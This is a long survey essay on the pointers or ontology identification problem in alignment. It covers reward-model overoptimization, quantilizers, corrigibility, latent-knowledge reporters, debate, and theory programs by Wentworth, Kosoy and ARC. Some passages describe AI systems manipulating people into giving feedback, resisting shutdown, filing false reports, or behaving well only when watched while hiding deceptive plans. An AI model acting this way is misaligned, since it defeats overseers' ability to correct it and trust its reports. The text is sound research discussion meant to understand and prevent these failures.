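Another objection is that the plan needs very good tools for reading an AI's internals, while other schemes can use poor ones. In a debate, for instance, one AI could point out that its opponent is thinking about pathogens, even if nobody can identify the opponent's goal.

Steven Byrnes's *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023) makes a similar proposal for future AI designed like the brain. Such an AI would have a world model and, separately, a value function that rates each thought as good or bad. A thought's rating depends on the ratings of its parts. For example, a person who comes to love the moon will also like moon-themed trading cards and hate the idea of a villain blowing the moon up. Byrnes suggests that designers could produce the same effect with "human flourishing" by recording which activations appear in the AI when people in videos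 say those words, then editing the value function to rate that concept extremely highly.

He recognized that these activations might represent "a person saying 'human flourishing' in a video", and suggested studying when they occur and what they connect to before relying on them. He was less worried that the AI would trick itself into believing that people were flourishing, because it would judge a plan to do so by its present concept of flourishing, as an agent might score the future with its current reward program.

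A commenter replied that the solution protects only the distinctions that the concept already makes. If someone can't tell a genuine smile from a pained one, her efforts to make people happy will in practice be efforts to make them smile. Byrnes answered that people can value things they never see. The commenter agreed, but said that people still need some way to represent the difference between those things and imitations of them.

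### How a search selects errors

A concept can make most distinctions correctly and still be a poor goal. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* argues that a system learns each concept only as precisely as its training requires. An AI may therefore have a concept that matches ours but is too imprecise to use as the target of a search.

A simple model shows what an imprecise concept does to a search. Each option has a true value V, and the AI's concept gives it a score of V + E, where E is an error. Suppose V and E are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the AI picks the best-scoring of 1,000 options, the winner scores about 4.6 on average but is worth only about 2.3. The AI has selected for large errors as well as large values. Since the two vary equally, each contributes half of the score. In general,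 an option with score s is worth on average

s · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread.

An AI with a perfect concept would find an option worth about 3.2, so an AI whose concept has errors as large as the real differences between options still gets about 70% of the available value. Searching more options also continues to increase the value it gets, although the gap between score and value widens.

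This depends on how the errors are distributed. They could instead follow a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve near the middle but produces huge values far more often.

| Options searched (invented example) | True value of the winner, normal errors | True value of the winner, Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.006 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.000006 |

Among 1,000 Cauchy errors, the largest is usually more than 100, while true values hardly ever exceed 3. The search therefore almost always picks the option with the largest error, whatever its true value, and a designer would do nearly as well by choosing at random. Searching more makes things worse because it finds larger errors. The outcome depends on whether the errors or the true values are more extreme. If the true values followed the Cauchy distribution and the errors the normal one, the search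 would work very well.

If the errors in a concept's scores are independent of how good the options are, they can make a search useless, but they don't make the chosen option worse than average. The search does harm when the options the concept overrates most tend to be bad. For example, if an AI's concept of happiness responds to smiles, a harmful drug that forces people to smile could score higher than anything that makes them happy.

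### Experiments with reward models

The best-known experiments on how errors behave in trained networks are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The paper studies reward models, which are networks that learn from people's comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers then train a language model to write answers that the reward model rates highly.

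Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so Gao and his coauthors instead treated the ratings of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those ratings, and then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. They did this either with reinforcement learning or with best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the one the reward model scores highest is kept.

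They measured how far optimization had moved the language model from its starting point by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4. The true reward R, measured from the starting model's average, followed these curves:

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

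R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α describes how fast the true reward rises at first, and β describes how quickly the gains turn into losses. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the true reward under best-of-n sampling would peak at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which means choosing from about 1,400 answers. It would fall back to zero when d is 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000.

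Independent normal errors can't explain a decline, since with them a higher score always means a higher true value on average. Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to answers unlike those the reward model had learned from. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to score them higher and keeps doing so after the extra length stops helping.

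Larger reward models had a smaller β. More comparisons generally gave better results, and with fewer than about 2,000, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger language model started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but the gap between its predicted and true reward was about the same as for a smaller one.

Gao and colleagues warned that their 2022 models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so the curves might not hold for more capable systems. The experiments also left out any difference between what people choose and what they want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments as the ground truth, and another simple curve fitted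 about equally well.

The most recent study, by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asks how far a given amount of data allows a search to go. In their theory, the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a designer has M comparisons between pairs of answers. She may let the model move a divergence of K from its starting point, where K corresponds to d². The average gain in true reward is then at most

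σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. If K is small, the designer isn't searching enough to use her data. Once K passes roughly log(pM), further search can't find real improvements, because the data don't contain the information to identify them. The limit rises very slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

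Aouad and colleagues tested this by treating a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and training smaller models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on its judgments. The highest true reward that each small model led to grew roughly with the square root of log M. That formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation with clean judgments and about 95% to 96% with some noisy ones, though for the smallest model a formula using log M fitted about as well. They have not tested the law on human preferences yet. Their theory also assumes that the rewards themselves are normally distributed, and it limits the possible gain but does not estimate the size of the losses past the peak. They cite a more alarming theoretical result by Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy (March 2026), in which an agent that optimizes for outcomes among a very large number of possibilities does catastrophically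 badly with high probability.

The reward models in these experiments learned from at most a few hundred thousand comparisons. A concept such as warmth, which an AI has learned from all its training text, may be more precise than those reward models, so the peak could come later. But a designer might never see the peak. Gao and colleagues could plot it only because they had a model whose ratings they treated as the truth, and the vault's owner has no such model for the diamond. Training an AI to increase the activity of one of its own features could also change what the feature responds to.

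### Options for which a concept has no answer

In the calculations above, every option has a true value, which the AI's concept gets partly wrong. Some options may have no true value, because people haven't decided how the concept applies to them.

Byrnes considered people who alter their bodies or minds so much that they are no longer quite human. He conceded that an AI devoted to "human flourishing" might try to stop them, since their flourishing wouldn't match its concept well. People disagree about whether such a life counts as human flourishing.

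People who flourish are usually healthy, content, free to choose and busy with things they care about. Because these traits tend to occur together, a concept of flourishing learned from such people can leave open which of them matters most. Suppose a treatment would make everyone healthy and content for life but leave them with no wish to do anything. Someone would then have to decide how much of flourishing consists of contentment. Stuart Armstrong uses the term "concept extrapolation" for extending a concept to such cases. An AI that helps with everyday plans will seldom meet one, but an AI that searches for the plan with the most flourishing probably will, because the most extreme plans are least like anything people have seen.

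Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that this would be normal for an AI far more intelligent than people. Nobody can give an example of an option that no human could think of, so he imagines ants that have somehow aligned humans with their interests, and writes short memoirs in the voices of those humans.

In one memoir, the humans feel deep satisfaction when they spear an anteater that threatens a colony. They build vast anteater farms and release the animals next to ant colonies in order to spear them, and some of the anteaters eat a lot of ants first. The ants would object if they understood, so this still exploits errors.

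Other memoirs don't involve this mistake. Some humans are allowed to do only things that the ants would recognize, so they can lead infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal drug, and the colonies collapse. Other humans are allowed to do anything except change the Ant Hill, which is sacred. They colonize the galaxy to protect the ants' home planet, and never find out whether the ants would have liked to live elsewhere in slightly different hills. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. The humans accelerate a few ants to nearly the speed of light so that those ants can watch other colonies develop.

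Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer. An ant that could understand space travel would be a very different creature, so the council might learn little about the ants it serves from that creature's wishes. The council could maximize the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but it would then be acting on its own idea of what is good for ants, not theirs.

The argument depends heavily on whether such an AI would exceed people by as much as people exceed ants. One reply is that ants can't learn what a fungus is, but people have, and an AI could help people understand new options too. Conitzer considers this reply but isn't convinced, suggesting that quantum physics may already be near the limit of what people can grasp intuitively. He restricts his conclusion to AI that exceeds people by that much, and thinks that existing approaches may still be useful for weaker systems, including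 dangerous ones. A milder form of the problem doesn't require such a gap, since people can fully understand the treatment that leaves everyone content and idle and still disagree about whether it is flourishing.

### Searching less

If hard search causes the trouble, the obvious remedy is to search less. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that starts from a distribution of actions people trust, such as those a competent human might take, and picks at random from the top few percent by score rather than choosing the best.

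With normal errors, as in the example above, a random pick from the top tenth of options is worth about 1.2 on average, compared with 2.3 for the highest-scoring of 1,000 options. With Cauchy errors, the random pick is worth about 0.3 and the highest-scoring option about 0.006. So a quantilizer does worse than choosing the highest-scoring option when the concept is good, but better when the concept is bad.

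Quantilization also limits the risk of disaster. Suppose one trusted action in 10,000 would be catastrophic and the AI's concept mistakenly gives all such actions the highest scores. An agent that searches hard will almost certainly choose one. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1% has at most a 1% chance of choosing one, because catastrophic actions make up at most a hundredth of that group.

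A 1% chance is high for an agent that acts often, because over 100 independent choices the probability of at least one catastrophe could reach 63%. The designer can reduce the risk by having the agent pick from the top half instead, but then the agent does little better than the people it imitates. The method is also poor at finding anything new. If only one trusted action in a billion would lead to a cure for a disease, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% has at most one chance in ten million of choosing it.

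Gao and colleagues tested another kind of limit, a penalty during reinforcement learning for moving away from the starting model. In their setup, the penalty worked like stopping training early and didn't raise the language model's true reward at any given distance from the starting model, though they thought this might depend on the settings. A limit can therefore prevent losses without improving the concept, but the designer still has to decide where to set it. For reward models, Aouad and colleagues offer a guide based on the number of comparisons used in training. Nobody has a similar count for a concept that an AI has learned from text.

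### Agents that don't try to impress a grader

In essays from 2022, Alexander Turner, who proposed attainable utility preservation, argued against building an agent that searches for the plan a grader rates most highly, whether the grader is a person, a reward model or a concept inside the agent. Such an agent has a reason to find the grader's mistakes, so the grader would have to be right about every plan the agent could think of.

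People don't seem to pursue their values like this. A father who wants his daughter to be happy thinks of a few sensible plans and picks one. He doesn't search all possible plans for the one that would most convince him she is happy, and he would probably see such a plan as a trick if someone described it to him. His concept of her happiness is imperfect, but he isn't looking for plans that exploit its flaws.

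The objection applies most directly to Wentworth's proposal, which would attach a powerful search to a single concept. It fits the commenter's point that much of an AI's skill is in which plans it thinks of. If those plans come from habits formed by caring about people, few of them will exploit errors. Byrnes's AI is harder to classify because its value function both rates thoughts as they come up and shapes which ones the AI pursues.

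Turner's argument is a good reason to avoid the crudest designs. It is less clear how well the argument holds for a very capable AI, which would consider many more plans than the father does. Whenever such an AI compares plans by how well they fit its concept, it will tend to choose the ones that the concept overrates. Designers also don't yet know how to reliably train an AI to have the father's habits.

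### Updating the concept

Designers could also correct the AI's concept as new cases arise, but Byrnes explains in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (August 2025) why this is hard. The kind of AI he envisions learns how the world works and adjusts its desires to fit a reward signal. If the adjustment continues, the desires match the signal ever more closely, including its mistakes. An AI that gets reward when people give positive feedback might eventually force them to give it. If the adjustment stops, the AI can't learn those mistakes, but it keeps learning about the world and has to decide for itself what "human flourishing" means in new situations, with nobody correcting it. Byrnes counts both Wentworth's plan and his own among those in which the adjustment stops.

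He also describes a compromise that he thinks human compassion uses. In his account, people learn what suffering is like mainly from others who are physically present. They then apply that understanding to people they will never meet, and even to imaginary aliens, but don't revise it when nobody is there. So a person who could harm distant aliens for a trivial benefit wouldn't learn that this is fine, even though no one would ever find out.

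A boiler controller could work in a similar way, revising its concept of a warm room only while an engineer is there to feel the temperature and using the concept unchanged otherwise. Heating the thermometer with a flame in an empty room would then teach it nothing. This helps with errors as long as the controller can recognize when the engineer is really there, which takes another concept. It doesn't help with questions the engineer can't answer either, such as whether the treatment that leaves people content and idle makes them flourish.

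By the end of 2025, Byrnes had become more pessimistic about his plan. In *My AGI safety research*, he wrote that it has severe problems that may be unsolvable, and that he is most concerned about how badly it fits an AI that keeps learning and meeting new situations. His alternative is to give an AI something like human social instincts, since at least some people grow up wise and kind. He worries that those instincts may produce good behavior only in someone who thinks at human speed and lives among others of roughly equal power.

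## What the proposals share and where they differ

A boiler controller of the kind Byrnes describes can safely revise its concept of a warm room only if it can tell when an engineer is really there. Most of the other proposals also need an AI to get at least one human concept right, which fits Wentworth's belief that the pointers problem is an obstacle to nearly all of them. But they don't all need the same concepts, and some would still work with a much looser match between the AI's concept and the human one than others would.

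### Six proposals side by side

| Proposal | Human concepts it must refer to | Whose model holds them | How exact the match must be | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value learning | Everything a person's values mention, and what counts as a mistake of hers | The AI's | Very exact, because the AI searches for whatever scores best | The AI pursues something else, perhaps where nobody is looking |
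| Intent alignment | The principal and what she wants | The AI's | Rough at first, if the AI keeps learning | She can correct errors about her tastes, but not easily errors about who she is or what "wanting" means |
| Corrigibility | The principal, an instruction, shutdown, manipulation | The AI's | Exact for these few, loose for the rest | The AI influences her in a way that its concept of manipulation misses |
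| Eliciting latent knowledge | Whatever people ask about, such as the diamond's location | The AI's, translated into the questioner's | Right on clear-cut questions | The AI gives false reports in the cases nobody can check |
| Amplification | The concepts in people's questions | People's, with assistants copying how they use them | As exact as people's own use | The answers repeat human errors |
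| Debate | The concepts in the claims the judge settles | The judge's | Exact for the claims at the bottom of the debate | Training rewards the debater who exploits the error |

People disagree most about how exact the match must be. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* concedes that even small flaws in motivation could be a serious problem in some kinds of AI, but argues that nobody should aim to build those. According to the paper, an AI that follows instructions safely would tolerate much larger errors. Its most important motivations are those that make it reject options for rogue behavior, and its long-term aims matter much less. This is plausible for simple cases, since a controller can refuse to copy itself to another computer without any subtle idea of human welfare. It is less plausible for manipulation. Soares and colleagues had a short formal description of manipulation,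 and their agent still found a way around it with a coin and a mechanical arm.

The damage from an error also depends on whether anyone notices it. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis from the University of Tartu, reproduces Stuart Armstrong's ranking of possible outcomes for an agent's goal in an ontological crisis. Armstrong saw no danger if the world became incomprehensible to the agent, and little if its goal turned into something it couldn't influence. He considered a scrambled goal that it could influence very dangerous, although people might detect the change. He rated a goal that had picked up a lot of noise as the most dangerous, because that would be hard to detect. By this ranking, a controller that shuts off the heating in January is less worrying than one that keeps most rooms warm and has a slightly wrong idea of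 the others. An assistant that overlooks a worn pump is also hard to catch, but it isn't searching for ways to make pumps fail.

### If ontology identification came for free

Suppose a method could take any human concept and any AI and find the function of the AI's variables that matches the concept, or report that none exists. Some proposals would benefit much more than others.

Eliciting latent knowledge would benefit most from the device. The vault's owner could enter "the diamond is in the vault" and read off what the predictor had inferred, without training a reporter. She would still have to think of the right questions, and the device would not help when the AI knew something that no human concept described.

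Corrigibility would benefit much less. The agent that Soares and colleagues studied had the shutdown button and the shutdown actions built into its model, and it still left the cranes running. An exact concept of manipulation would have let its designers forbid more, but they would still have needed a goal that gave the agent no reason to resist correction.

A value learner would have the inputs to a person's utility function but not the function itself. Alice's decision to call in the poker game is consistent with opposite values, no matter how well the AI understands money and Bob. If the device also worked on brains, the AI could use it to learn how likely Alice thought Bob was to win, and therefore what she wanted from that hand. But that wouldn't show what she would want in situations she has never considered. The AI might also still benefit from changing her into someone who only wants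 jigsaw puzzles.

For intent alignment, the device would find "what the manager wants" if that phrase refers to one thing, which Christiano himself doubted. Developers would then have to get the AI to try to achieve it.

A device that looks for an AI's counterparts to human concepts would give amplification and debate a new tool. If the pump network had a variable for a crack inside the sealed casing, people could read it, and a debater could cite it. Neither method could use the nameless pattern in the 2,000 features, because the device starts from concepts humans already have. In the debate over whether a large number is prime, the judge could check what the debaters themselves believed, so the honest one would no longer have to find the false step.

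Some questions might take too long to settle by argument. In a discussion under Demski's *The Pointers Problem*, one participant tried to link Armstrong's hypothesis that every bad proposal has an objection people could understand to PSPACE, the class of problems that an idealized debate can settle. The pessimistic reply was that people, given enough time to reflect, might recognize important features of a plan that no such debate could establish.

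### If one of the proposals worked

Eliciting latent knowledge comes closest to meeting Wentworth's definition, because a reporter that translated faithfully would be a function from the AI's variables to human ones. The translation would cover only one AI, and only clear-cut questions, since Christiano and colleagues set aside borderline cases like carbon-14. A reporter that answers people's questions well might also fail if its answers became the target of a hard search.

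If value learning succeeded, the AI's objective would refer to the right things, so a correspondence would exist somewhere inside it. But its designers might not know where, and then they would have no method to use on the next AI.

An AI with the right intentions would try to find out which parts of another network represent the diamond if its principal asked. But Christiano's definition requires only that it try, and it could be bad at research. The same is true of a corrigible AI that does what its principal asks. The narrower proposals, such as Thornley's for agents that don't care how long they run, could succeed completely without helping anyone find those parts.

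Amplification and debate could succeed without ontology identification, because people apply their own concepts throughout. Either method could also be used to attempt ontology identification, by asking the tree of humans where a network's concept of a diamond is or by having two debaters argue about it. That would work if the question could be divided into steps that people can check, but the pump example gives some reason to doubt that it always can.

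### Finding a concept and caring about it

The comments under Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* include an early argument about how to classify the difficulties that would remain even with a perfect translation. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, expected an advanced AI to understand very well what he meant by English words, and even what a more intelligent version of himself would want them to refer to, and he asked why this wouldn't solve the pointers problem. Wentworth replied with an example of an AI trained to maximize how often he pushes a button. If he offers to push it in return for a fusion power generator design, the AI may know exactly what he means and still give him a design with side effects that he won't notice until he has pushed the button.

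Ngo thought the example mixed up two problems. One was to find the variables in the AI's model that match a human concept, which he thought English sentences could do. The other was to make the AI care about them, which he called the motivation problem. He suggested that alignment consists of these two problems together. To show the difference, he imagined talking with an alien until both agreed completely about what human happiness is, and then learning that the alien didn't care about it. He also pointed out that ghosts cause trouble only for finding the right variable.

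Wentworth argued that an AI may well have a variable for happiness, but its designers have to know which one it is, or have some other way to single it out, before they can base a reward on it. Ngo objected that singling it out would mean something different for every mind. An alien that obeys any command it understands would need only a precise sentence, one that learns from rewards would need labeled examples, and one that changes its values only under neurosurgery would need a surgeon who knew the right neurons. Wentworth replied that all these cases share the step of singling out what is meant. The sentence has to cover everything the alien wouldn't guess, the examples must reward only the intended thing, and the surgeon has to change the right neurons.

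He agreed that much of alignment lies outside the pointers problem, including corrigibility and inner alignment, which concerns whether a trained AI adopts the objective that its training rewards. He regarded outer alignment, which concerns whether that objective is what people want, as mostly the pointers problem.

Between them, Ngo and Wentworth describe three jobs: finding the concept, building an objective that refers to it, and getting an AI to adopt that objective. Ontology identification is the first job. Wentworth's pointers problem also includes the second, and Ngo's motivation problem combines the second and third. Each job can fail while the others succeed. A designer might know exactly which variable represents a warm room, reward the controller based on it, and still end up with a controller that has only learned a habit of repairing boilers.

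Another commenter pointed out that Ngo's premise, "the AI understands what I mean", has two readings. The AI's words could refer to the same things in the world as the speaker's, or the AI could be very good at predicting what the speaker will do when she uses those words and at using them to get her to do things. The commenter asked whether getting better at the second would bring the first, and left the question open. A human simulator in the vault suggests that it wouldn't necessarily, because the simulator predicts the owner's answers perfectly but is wrong about the diamond.

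### Demski's five problems

Demski divides the subject more finely in his own *The Pointers Problem*. In the background he puts Goodhart's law, which he takes to mean that an approximate version of somebody's values is almost never good enough to optimize. He then lists five problems:

- Amplified values: people can't evaluate options well enough to want an AI that maximizes their evaluations, and it is hard to say what evaluating them better would mean.
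- Compressed pointers: designers can only give an AI a little information, and it has to be enough for the AI to learn the rest in the right way.
- Identifiability: a person's behavior fits too many different values.
- Ontology mismatch: the AI may lack the variables in which a person's values are written.
- Wireheading and manipulation: an AI that serves people's values may gain by changing them.

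Value learning runs into all of these problems. Intent alignment and corrigibility are attempts at a compressed pointer. Demski classes amplification, debate, coherent extrapolated volition and recursive reward modeling as answers to the problem of amplified values. Coherent extrapolated volition defines people's values as what they would think if they were somewhat smarter, knew more and had grown up together for longer. In recursive reward modeling, people specify what they want with the help of powerful agents that they have aligned in the same way. Demski asks that any such proposal include an abstract statement of what a better judgment is and a concrete way of getting there. In amplification, the tree of humans is the statement, and the training method that approximates the tree is the way of getting there. Coherent extrapolated volition mainly supplies the statement.

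Wentworth commented that people only ever compare options, so amplification has to help them compare options that differ in complicated ways, such as two plans for heating a city, but never has to help them judge how good the whole world is.

Demski found the five problems so entangled that they can look like one. A poor solution to ontology mismatch can give an AI a reason to manipulate people, such as by convincing them that it has cured their depression instead of curing it. Solving mismatch well might help with several of the problems at once. He thought his own standard, which requires an AI's estimates to track the truth according to people's beliefs, dealt with both mismatch and amplified values.

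Demski also suggested giving an AI feedback on how it thinks. A controller rewarded for warm readings can explain its rewards by the reading or by the warmth of the room. The reading usually predicts the rewards slightly better, but people could teach the controller that the room's warmth is the better way to think about them. He expected similar lessons to help with manipulation, mismatch and amplification. One participant in the discussion noted that feedback on outputs alone can't distinguish a model that has learned the intended concept from one that models the people giving the feedback. Feedback on thinking would require someone to read the model's thoughts and find the concept in them.

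Demski acknowledged that the list is limited because it assumes designers want to load human values into an AI. He thought approaches that don't rely on modeling people were neglected. He also wrote that the pointers problem is arguably all of outer alignment, though he preferred to treat it as one way of looking at outer alignment that emphasizes pointing.

### Ontology identification as an umbrella term

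Finding a concept may involve several problems. Pärnpuu argues that "ontology identification" covers many kinds of change in a world model, some much easier to handle than others.

Some changes concern the level of detail. In the easiest ones, a law connects the old category to the new one, as when physicists explain heat by the motion of molecules, and the agent only has to find the law. The task is harder when many lower-level arrangements produce the same higher-level state. Two people who burn their hands are both in pain, though their brains differ, and no single law connects brain states to pain. The hardest changes replace the old concepts altogether. Newton and Einstein both explain how the planets move, but they mean different things by "mass", and more observations won't turn one meaning into the other. Pärnpuu thinks the agent then has to understand the theories themselves.

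Other changes concern context. Suppose an agent drives people to work because this helps the economy, and it then learns how large the universe is. Measured against the universe, one trip achieves almost nothing, so the agent might give up driving. Pärnpuu thinks it should ignore the new context. But a program that has learned to write using only letters should take punctuation into account when it discovers it, because punctuation can turn a statement into a question. Social context also matters, since a gesture can be harmless in one country and an insult in another. Pärnpuu adds goals about things that turn out not to exist, such as finding a nonexistent sister, which resembles Demski's case of the ghosts.

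He makes only a weak form of this claim. A unified solution may exist, but researchers would do better to start with the easier kinds of change. That seems sensible, and the proposals also differ in which kinds they face. An agent that only has to know whether it is still running might get by with a few laws connecting "running" to whatever its model contains. A value learner would face every kind of change, and pain is among the first concepts it would need.

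The weak point is that an agent has to recognize which kind of change it is facing. For a change of context, Pärnpuu suggests that the agent simulate both models and keep the one with which it achieves its goal more often. The writing program would keep punctuation, because its texts would look more like human texts. The same test would mislead the boiler controller if its goal were a warm reading, because a model that included the flame would raise its success rate. Pärnpuu recognizes part of this problem, noting that the test doesn't show whether a change really is one of context and that a derailed measure of success may keep producing wrong results.

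### When moving a difficulty is progress

All six proposals move the difficulty to another step. A proposal is circular if that step requires the same concepts, matched just as exactly, with no better way to catch errors. It makes progress if the AI needs fewer concepts, if a looser match is enough, if people can see and correct mistakes, or if the concept can stay with someone who already has it.

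Corrigibility helps little when people fail to notice bad plans, even if the system recognizes almost all of their objections. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the boiler controller misjudges what the manager wants in 5% of its plans. If it ignores her objections, all of those plans go ahead. If she notices 80% of them and the controller recognizes 99% of her objections, the bad plans that go ahead make up only about 1% of all its plans. Perfect recognition of her objections would barely lower that share, from 1.04% to 1%. But if the controller searches hard and finds bad plans that she notices only 10% of the time, the share rises to about 4.5%.

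Corrigibility shortens the list of concepts that designers must specify, but this helps only while the principal can judge what the AI does. Harms's version helps less, because it still needs the principal's values in the AI's model. Intent alignment similarly reduces the need to specify a person's tastes in advance, because the AI can learn them as it goes. But it is circular if "what the person wants" can be defined only by spelling out that person's values.

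Value learning spares designers from writing the values down, but it does not help with ontology mismatch. An AI that has inferred how much people want to be rid of depression needs a variable for depression as much as an AI that was told this.

Eliciting latent knowledge leaves the difficulty almost where it was. Christiano and colleagues restate much of it as a training problem, with an example vault, two possible reporters and a rule for when a strategy has failed. This lets people propose solutions and show exactly where they fail, as they did for the prize. Leaving out borderline cases also makes the task smaller, at least until an AI optimizes for the reports and those cases start to matter.

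Amplification and debate rely on people's own grasp of the concept instead of locating it in the AI, so they lose whatever the AI knows that people can't put into words or check. If people try to recover that knowledge with a labeled network like Barnes's, they have to check the labels, which is ontology identification again.

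## Solving the problem directly or expecting it to dissolve

Most of the proposals move the difficulty to another step, and some researchers work on that step directly. Others expect the problem to dissolve, because language models learned from human writing and seem to have picked up human concepts. Far more people work as if the second group were right. Arb Research estimates that the training teams at AI companies have over 500 people doing iterative alignment, which means training a model toward better behavior based on its outputs. One assumption listed for this work is that models learn "a fundamentally humanish ontology". The *Natural abstractions* entry in the same survey, Shallow Review, lists between 1 and 10 full-time researchers on natural abstractions.

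### Wentworth and Lorell's search for a theory of concepts

In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth's annual update to his research plan, he and Lorell still hope to understand abstraction well enough to read an AI's concepts reliably, then choose a good one and retarget the AI's search toward it.

They can start from the physical world. In their gas example, after a short time even a superintelligent observer can predict the gas only from its energy, volume and number of molecules, so any mind that predicts gases well has a use for those quantities. According to a more general result they call the Telephone Theorem, information that travels far or lasts a long time must be approximately conserved.

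This theorem and the ones on natural latents specify which information a good concept carries, but not how a mind would represent it. They also don't explain the laws that connect concepts, such as the gas laws, or how to fill in realistic details from a summary.

In the other direction, researchers would train several kinds of network on real-world data, look for structures that appear in all of them, and work backward to the patterns in the world that produced those structures. Wentworth and Lorell call this direction much more open.

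They describe natural latents as arguably the only rigorous foothold anyone has on the problem. They are now mainly trying to find the next one, and they don't know what it will look like. A year earlier, Wentworth had expected to turn from theory to practice and eventually build a product that people would use.

Wentworth considers theory running ahead of practice a warning sign for his own program. The 2022 edition of *The Plan* reported that theory had progressed faster than he expected and practice more slowly. He and a colleague had tried to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and basically failed. The 2025 update lists theorems and open questions but no method for finding a given concept in a trained network. So theory is still ahead of practice, though a handful of people couldn't be expected to close that gap quickly.

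### Critics of the theory

Several commenters on the 2025 update thought the theory covers very little of what people already know about concepts. One compared Wentworth and Lorell to the philosophers Francis Bacon criticized for jumping from a few examples to the most general laws. This commenter, who had studied some linguistics, found that natural latents lump together things that an introductory course separates, such as a particular tree and the category of trees.

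Another commenter guessed that at least 10,000 people in history have contributed as much to the understanding of concepts, and could be persuaded to lower the number to 1,000 but not to 100. On this view, asking for the formula for good concepts is like asking for one for a strong economy. Many ideas go into either, so nobody should expect a definitive theory soon. The first commenter disagreed, ranking Wentworth's philosophical work on alignment above most academic philosophy, but doubted that the mathematics is useful.

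The numbers are impressions, but the complaint about trees is specific. Wentworth and Lorell's theory can treat a single dog and dogs in general differently by comparing different sets of observations, but someone has to choose those sets. The critics would be wrong if one definition handled a long and varied list of ordinary concepts. The list of test cases proposed in June 2026, which ranges from balls to monogamy, would test this fairly, but the theory has so far dealt mostly with the physical concepts on it.

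A critic also objected to the plan's last step. Suppose a clever person will live alone on an island for 50 years with plenty of supplies, and a small edit to his brain is meant to make him spend much of that time on one problem in number theory. The critic argued that sooner or later he would ask himself why he was working on it. If the edit removed his ability to ask such questions, he would probably lose the ability to do mathematics too, because a mathematician constantly has to ask what is worth working on. Someone replied that people can make plans for goals they don't have, and that these plans are nearly as good as the ones they make for themselves. The critic accepted this for about ten minutes of thought but not for a lifetime, because a person's values are spread through his habits, principles and interests.

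### Kosoy's proofs

In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Will Petillo explains that someone might want a mathematical theory because people can discuss what it means for an AI to have goals but can't settle the question while the words are so imprecise.

In her funding request *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy writes that her theory should eventually make it possible to prove that an alignment method works under clearly stated assumptions. Her current candidate is Physicalist Superimitation.

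The loose coarse model described earlier, which permits a whole set of probability distributions, uses ideas from infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy's theory of learning. The topic page *Infra-Bayesianism* also lists her 2021 work on naturalized induction, the problem of how an agent can form beliefs about a world it is part of. The diamond maximizer would need to solve that problem if it ran on a computer inside the universe it was converting. In 2025 Kosoy announced two papers, *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* and *Ambiguous Online Learning*. Both develop the general theory of learning, and the alignment method remains a candidate.

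It would count against her program if the finished proofs needed assumptions that no real AI could meet. Nobody can check this yet, because no proof is finished.

### From reporters to explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) began with the problem of the vault and its reporter. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) reports that this problem made sense as philosophy but was hard to turn into experiments on current models. ARC has since moved to predicting what a network will do from its weights, without relying on samples of its behavior.

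The matching sampling principle, which ARC adopted about a year ago, states that for any type of network with random weights, some method of this kind can estimate average behavior at least as well as running the network on random inputs. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) illustrates the idea with whole numbers below 2³⁰, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score.

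Suppose someone checks 1,000 of the numbers and finds 520 even and 480 odd, so the scores add up to 40. Ordinary sampling divides by 1,000 and estimates 0.04, which assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. ARC's kind of estimator starts from the guess that the unchecked scores cancel out, so it divides 40 by 2³⁰ and gets about 0.00000004. If the guess is wrong, ARC expects the pattern to have a reason that somebody could find and add to the estimator.

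The distinction matters for an AI that behaves well only when people are watching. Samples of its good behavior reveal little about what it does unobserved, but an estimate built from its weights might show how often it would do something catastrophic. Developers could then train the AI to lower that estimate.

ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling for simple networks with random weights. Trained networks are much harder, because training gives them structure. ARC plans to track how that structure forms during training, but admits that it doesn't fully understand a single nontrivial problem of this type. It would regard continued failure on small examples as a huge red flag. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* adds that a hidden plan to deceive people may contribute nothing to a model's performance, so an explanation of the performance could leave out the plan.

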